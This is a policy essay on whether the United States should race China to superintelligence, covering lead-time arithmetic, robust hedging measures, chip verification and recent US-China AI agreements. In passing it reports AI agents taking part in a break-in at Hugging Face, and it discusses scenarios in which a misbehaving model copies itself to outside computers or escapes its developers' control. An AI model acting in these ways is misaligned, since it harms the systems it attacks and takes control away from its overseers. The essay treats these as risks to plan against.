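The best argument for racing is that a leader has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could "cash in" part of it for extra safety work during an intelligence explosion. A country eight months ahead could use six of those months for safety work and still be first, which a one-month lead would not allow. AI systems might do years' worth of safety research in those six months, if their developers could trust the results.

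The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, since a leader is safer with a larger lead when the competitors' positions are known. But a country that extends its lead by cutting precautions gives up the safety it wanted from that lead. Export controls and better protection of model weights can lengthen a lead without weakening precautions, although they may make a rival more hostile.

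Whether a company can take time for safety work also depends on its lead over domestic competitors. If American models are six months ahead of China's but two American companies are only a month apart, neither can spend five months on safety without losing ground to the other. They would need an agreement or a law to use the national lead for that work.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use its lead this way. The Trump administration has made dominance a goal, but they think it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right aims. Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China wouldn't attack first and would later accept American safety rules. Still, a lead gives a future president options that a close race would not, even if the current president wouldn't use them.

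The other main argument, which critics of a moratorium often make, is that if one side halts, the less careful side wins. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that a halt by America alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Suppose a careful country has a 10 per cent chance of losing control at its normal pace and 20 per cent if it races, while its rival's chance is 30 per cent. Suppose also that racing raises the careful country's chance of being first from 80 to 90 per cent.

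| The careful country's choice | Someone loses control | The rival wins and keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 30% | 70% |
| Keep its normal pace | 14% | 14% |
| Race | 21% | 7% |

Halting alone is the worst option here, which supports the critics, but it doesn't follow that the country should race. Compared with the normal pace, racing makes loss of control seven percentage points more likely and a rival's controlled victory seven points less likely, so it makes sense only to someone who thinks the rival's victory would be worse than losing control.

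The argument also assumes that China is the less careful side. There is some evidence for this in the purported transcript of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour meeting with investors, in which nobody raised the dangers of AGI. But an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face. If both sides are equally careless, a halt by one still gives the other the lead, but it raises the chance of losing control by less.

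### Amodei's middle course

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow AI development while keeping America ahead of China. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for other companies. Its support for tighter chip controls fits this plan, because American companies can slow down more safely if China can't catch up quickly. The plan would also let them use the national lead to slow down together, instead of each waiting for the others to go first.

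*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a study prompted by Amodei's proposal, examines when two firms would choose to slow down. Each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and the danger depends on how far AI is ahead of safety. If the firms are tied, they pause when AI is moderately beyond the safe level but race when it is well beyond it, which suggests that a slowdown should start early. Faster progress in safety also favours a slower pace, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as AI can.

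Trump objected that America should simply win. A more serious objection is that the two halves of Amodei's plan conflict. Global cooperation needs China, but China has little reason to slow down if America is restricting its access to chips to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman point out that in 2024 Amodei called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who had read that might see a joint slowdown as a way to preserve America's lead.

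The size of the lead also limits how long the Americans can slow down under the plan. If they are about half a year ahead, they have only a few months before they must speed up again or accept a tie. Those months could be very useful close to superintelligence, but far less so if companies use them years too early. Timing is difficult because the study of the two firms also gives a reason not to wait too long.

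Anthropic would also benefit from some versions of the plan, because an agreed slowdown could protect the leading companies from competitors that want to catch up. Governments therefore have good reason to prefer outside evaluators to the companies' own assurances. But slowing down would also reduce Anthropic's revenue, and the plan could still be a good one even if Anthropic benefits from it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attributes the pressure to race to impatience for the rewards, disregard for harm to others, and competition with rivals. An agreement between companies mainly reduces the pressure from competition. A company with no competitors might still move faster than is good for everyone else, so safety rules would be useful even if China dropped out of the race.

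### What the dispute depends on

The argument comes down to a comparison. Let g be how much racing lowers the chance that a rival wins and keeps control, and V how bad that would be. Let r be how much racing raises the chance of losing control, and L how bad that would be. Leaving out war, racing makes a country safer if

g × V > r × L.

In the earlier example with closely correlated arrival dates, lengthening a lead from four months to eight raised the leader's chance of being first from 70 to 85 per cent. That makes g at most 15 percentage points. Someone who thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as a rival's victory should then accept no more than 1.5 points of extra risk of losing control, while someone who thinks the two are equally bad could accept up to 15.

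People who agree about V and L may still disagree about r, which nobody has measured. Losing a few months of alignment work will hardly matter if alignment is easy, or if it is so hard that a few more months wouldn't be enough, though in the second case the country shouldn't build a superintelligence at all. Speed is most dangerous between these extremes, where a developer could solve the problem with a little more time.

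The value of g depends on how the rival responds. American acceleration lengthens the lead if China stays at its present pace. If China speeds up just as much, the lead stays the same and both countries take more risk. Beijing doesn't yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint might lengthen the lead at first, but it would also give Beijing a strong reason to start racing.

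## What to plan for when the winner is unknown

Washington has to prepare for superintelligence without knowing who will build it first, or whether anyone will. A plan that works only if America is first would leave the country unprepared if a rival is, because it takes years to secure networks, build vaccine factories or work out an agreement with Beijing.

Britain had this problem in Singapore. Between the world wars, it planned to send its main fleet from Europe if Japan attacked. When Japan attacked in December 1941, most of the fleet was fighting Germany and Italy. Japanese aircraft sank the two big warships Britain had sent, and Singapore surrendered ten weeks later.

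### How much preparation is worth

The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Let p be the chance that a rival is first, h the chance that it then does America serious harm, L the size of that harm, and r the share of it that preparation would prevent. Preparation is worth its cost C if

p × h × r × L > C.

Suppose L is $20 trillion, a little under two-thirds of what the American economy produces in a year. If h is 25 per cent and preparation would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the left side is p × $500 billion:

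| Chance that a rival is first | Most that preparation is worth |
|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion |
| 12% | $60 billion |
| 26% | $130 billion |
| 42% | $210 billion |

The last three rows use the low, middle and high estimates given earlier for China. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure that America will be first should be willing to spend $5 billion, about 0.5 per cent of the annual defence budget.

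Preparation is still useful if the United States also spends money on staying ahead. If new power stations and chip plants lowered the chance of a rival being first from 26 to 23 per cent, they would reduce the expected loss by $150 billion. Preparation alone would reduce it by $130 billion. Doing both would reduce it by $265 billion, nearly the sum of the two.

Calculations like this can mislead. A large enough L will justify almost anything. Someone who values human survival at $10,000 trillion would pay $25 billion to prepare for a one-in-10,000 chance. The same arithmetic can seem to justify a preventive attack, unless the analyst also counts the harm the attack would do. A measure that saves $130 billion but adds half a percentage point to the chance of a $50 trillion war costs more than it saves.

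The number r has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has tested a defence against a superintelligence. If nothing people can build would slow one down, preparation is nearly worthless against it. Preparation would still help against a rival whose system was new, short of chips or only somewhat better than America's.

An average can also understate a disaster. A 1 per cent chance of losing $20 trillion has the same expected loss as a certain bill for $200 billion, but a country can borrow $200 billion and carry on. This is a reason to spend more than the formula suggests.

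### Four cases

When the probabilities are this uncertain, it helps to look for measures that work tolerably well whatever happens. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out this approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). For superintelligence, there are four main cases:

- America is clearly first, by several months, and keeps control.
- America and a rival arrive within weeks of each other.
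- A rival is clearly first and keeps control.
- No state is in control, because the AI has escaped its developers or its weights have spread too widely for any government to contain.

The table gives a rough judgement of each measure from the American point of view.

| Measure | America first | Near tie | Rival first | No state in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Helps | Mixed | Helps a little | Mixed |
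| Laboratory security | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Helps |
| Faster building of power and chip plants | Helps | Helps | Helps | Harms |
| Hardened networks and nuclear command | Helps a little | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Defences against biological attack | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Shared capacity with allies | Helps a little | Helps | Helps | Mixed |
| Government access to frontier systems | Mixed | Helps | Helps | Helps |
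| Incident channel | Helps a little | Helps | Helps a little | Helps |
| Verified limits | Mixed | Helps | Mixed | Helps |
| Shared safety research | Helps a little | Helps | Mixed | Helps |

### Measures that protect a lead

Export controls are most useful if America is first, since a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. If China is first anyway, it will have fewer chips to run its superintelligence on. In a near tie, the controls might put America ahead, but they also give Beijing more reason to attack or to blockade Taiwan. If an AI escapes, having fewer chips abroad will limit where it can run, but the two governments may find it harder to work together against it.

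That last drawback is already visible. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the American rule of 16 November on renting chips. Three days later, Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety.

Better laboratory security has fewer drawbacks. It protects a lead from theft and makes it harder for a misbehaving model to copy itself to outside computers. If a rival is already ahead, security does little except protect America's efforts to catch up. But it also makes American projects harder for a nervous rival to observe, which is a reason to combine it with some agreed form of inspection.

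New power stations and chip plants are useful even if America comes second, because it would need computing power to catch up and to run its defences. But they take years to build. They are harmful if developers have lost control of the AI, because it would have more chips to run on, and they may also speed up the work that leads to that loss of control.

### Measures for a lost lead

A superintelligence would probably be far better than people at finding flaws in software, but it can't hack a system through a connection that doesn't exist. The safest parts of a nuclear command system are therefore those that can work without the wider network, such as separate radio links and written procedures that crews have practised. American companies can also use their best models to find and fix flaws in ordinary networks before a rival's AI finds them.

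Commanders also need a way to check what their computers show them. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no sign of an attack. A hacker could cause the same kind of false alarm on purpose. These precautions are especially valuable in a near tie, because a state that trusts its warning systems and its ability to retaliate has less reason to fire first.

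Mueller, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out another advantage of defences like these. Unlike a threat, which works only if the enemy believes it, a hardened network works whatever the enemy believes. But the country has to pay for the network in advance.

Defences against biological attack are useful in all four cases because they don't depend on whether the disease comes from a state, a terrorist with a downloaded model or an AI that nobody controls. Companies that sell DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can stockpile good masks. Vaccines take longer. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. A superintelligence might eliminate the two days of design, but shortening the 11 months that followed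 would take factories and faster trials.

Sharing capacity with allies means agreeing in advance that a country that loses data centres can use an ally's. It also gives America more laboratories in which to study a rival's system. Mueller includes allies' facilities among the ways to make AI infrastructure more resilient. Trump seems to want the opposite. On 20 November he said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That would keep more AI under American control and help protect it from theft, but it would leave fewer backup data centres.

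### What Washington has planned

The administration included several of these measures in its July 2025 action plan. It called for a centre to share information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure, and for institutions with federal research money to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. It also told the Pentagon to arrange priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

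The defence authorisation act that Congress passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including AGI, and to report by the end of January 2027. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme. Some members want to go much further. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence in November 2026.

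RAND has published more about the problem than about what to do in a particular emergency. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, lists dangers to compare strategies against, from sudden new weapons to AI systems that act on their own. RAND's later "rideout" strategy focuses on resilience.

The action plan doesn't cover what the president should do in the week after learning that China has a superintelligence. He would have to decide which networks to disconnect, whether to give one American company the others' chips, and how to answer a demand from Beijing. Officials may have a secret plan for this, as they do for many wars. But the companies and allies that would have to carry it out can't prepare if they haven't seen it.

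The government would also need to know what American companies had built, but they can still decline to give it early access to their models. If a rival is first, early access would let the government use the best American system for defence at once. If America is first, early access would help the president recognise the achievement but could also give him a dangerous amount of power. Access would be safer if Congress and the courts had to approve some uses.

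The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves this gap open. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

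An outside auditor might catch a company ignoring its own safety rules, which would make loss of control less likely. But a company racing against five others has a reason to leave the accord just when its safety rules start to hold it back. The accord also does nothing about a rival that develops superintelligence first.

### What verification can see

Each government will want proof that the other is keeping to any limits they agree on. Proof is easiest to get for chips, because they come from very few factories, and for data centres, because they are large and hot.

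The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore and couldn't be passed off as a chip in Singapore. The check doesn't show who is using the chip or for what.

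Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check the use as well. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would test whether the snapshots matched them. If a secret run used 5 per cent of the chips' time and inspectors checked n random snapshots, their chance of catching it would be

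1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With 60 snapshots, that is about 95 per cent. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about. If smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, as Epoch AI's central estimate suggests, inspectors could miss computing power equal to more than half of Colossus 2.

Better algorithms are much harder to detect, because they may exist only in a few files or in researchers' heads. They also weaken any limit on computing power. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, then after three years 1,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of 27,000 today, while using about 2 megawatts, which a factory could easily hide. The two governments would have to lower a limit every year just to keep capabilities where they were, and they would have to agree on how fast to lower it.

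Verified limits on AI development would be most valuable in a near tie, when each side is tempted to abandon precautions. If America is clearly ahead, the limits would reduce its lead but may reassure its rivals. If a rival cheats and develops superintelligence first, America will have slowed down for nothing. The limits are therefore more useful when inspectors can catch cheating before it gains a rival much.

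### The "AI cartel"

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they say AI falls into a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and are spread throughout the economy. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors checking what an AI model is for might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how the country intends to use it.

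Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. A cartel of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry a cryptographic mark, run on distinct hardware or use isolated networks. The members would audit one another and refuse to supply military AI to countries that didn't follow the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports.

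They take some encouragement from the history of rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. Later they put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the space launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Neither side did this for arms control.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments will be big buyers of military AI, so they could buy only from companies that join.

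The proposal would not stop a state from hiding a military system by leaving off the mark. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early rules make later cheating harder, and say that Iran's earlier commitments to inspections made its nuclear activities harder to conceal. But a hacking system may be easier to hide than Iran's nuclear activities, which needed buildings full of centrifuges, because it could run in the same data centre as a chatbot.

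They may also be too pessimistic about limits on AI itself. They say AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised factories. That argument is much stronger for software than for hardware, because one Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

In a footnote to the chapter that matters more for superintelligence, Vaynman and Volpe write that the cartel can work only if being first doesn't give a state a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its enemies. They also assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time. If superintelligence could give a state that advantage, the reward for cheating would be too large for the cartel to hold.

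### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg described this as the countries' first AI dialogue (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026), though officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024. On 25 September the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, with a further exchange by November. The Chinese announcement used the term "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

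The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It also didn't specify which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

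In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

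Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Even OpenAI was slow to learn of its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Washington could have used the channel immediately to deny ordering an attack, but couldn't have explained what had happened.

A channel is also useless if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends regular contact before anything goes wrong. Contact is most useful in a near tie or after a loss of control, when both governments need facts quickly. A rival that already has a decisive lead may not want to explain itself.

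On 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest start on shared safety research. If a rival is first, such research would make its system less likely to escape human control but more reliable as a weapon. Tests for dangerous behaviour are safer to share than training methods, which might help the rival build a stronger model.

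Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that the agreement isn't in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

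This promise goes further than what Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But one general could still approve a month of automated attacks at once, and it is unclear whether a large hacking campaign counts as a major operation. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, since automatic launch might appeal to a weaker state that was falling behind. China could be in that position if the United States were clearly ahead in AI.

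On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, a change from his earlier opposition to new rules. He gave no details, KJZZ reports. The two are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. Still, a working incident channel would require very little, and officials who have used it for small incidents would know whom to call in a large one.

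### Where to start

The first measures to fund are laboratory security, hardened networks and nuclear command, and biological defences. They help in at least three of the four cases and do no serious harm in the fourth. An incident channel belongs with them because it costs little. The country would want most of these measures even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, because it already faces spies, hackers and epidemics.

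Faster building is harder to judge because it is valuable in three cases and harmful in the fourth. The decision therefore depends on how likely developers are to lose control. One compromise is to build the power stations and chip plants but let developers use the extra computing power for stronger models only after outside testers have checked the previous ones. The country would then have the chips if it fell behind, but would not have to use them all to speed up development immediately.

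Export controls and verified limits work against each other, but Washington could ease the controls in exchange for verification. It could offer China some chips it now withholds, on condition that the chips transmit their location and China allows inspections. Beijing might refuse, since it has turned away most of the H200 chips it could already buy. If it accepted, China would have more computing power, but inspectors could see where some of it was and what it was being used for.
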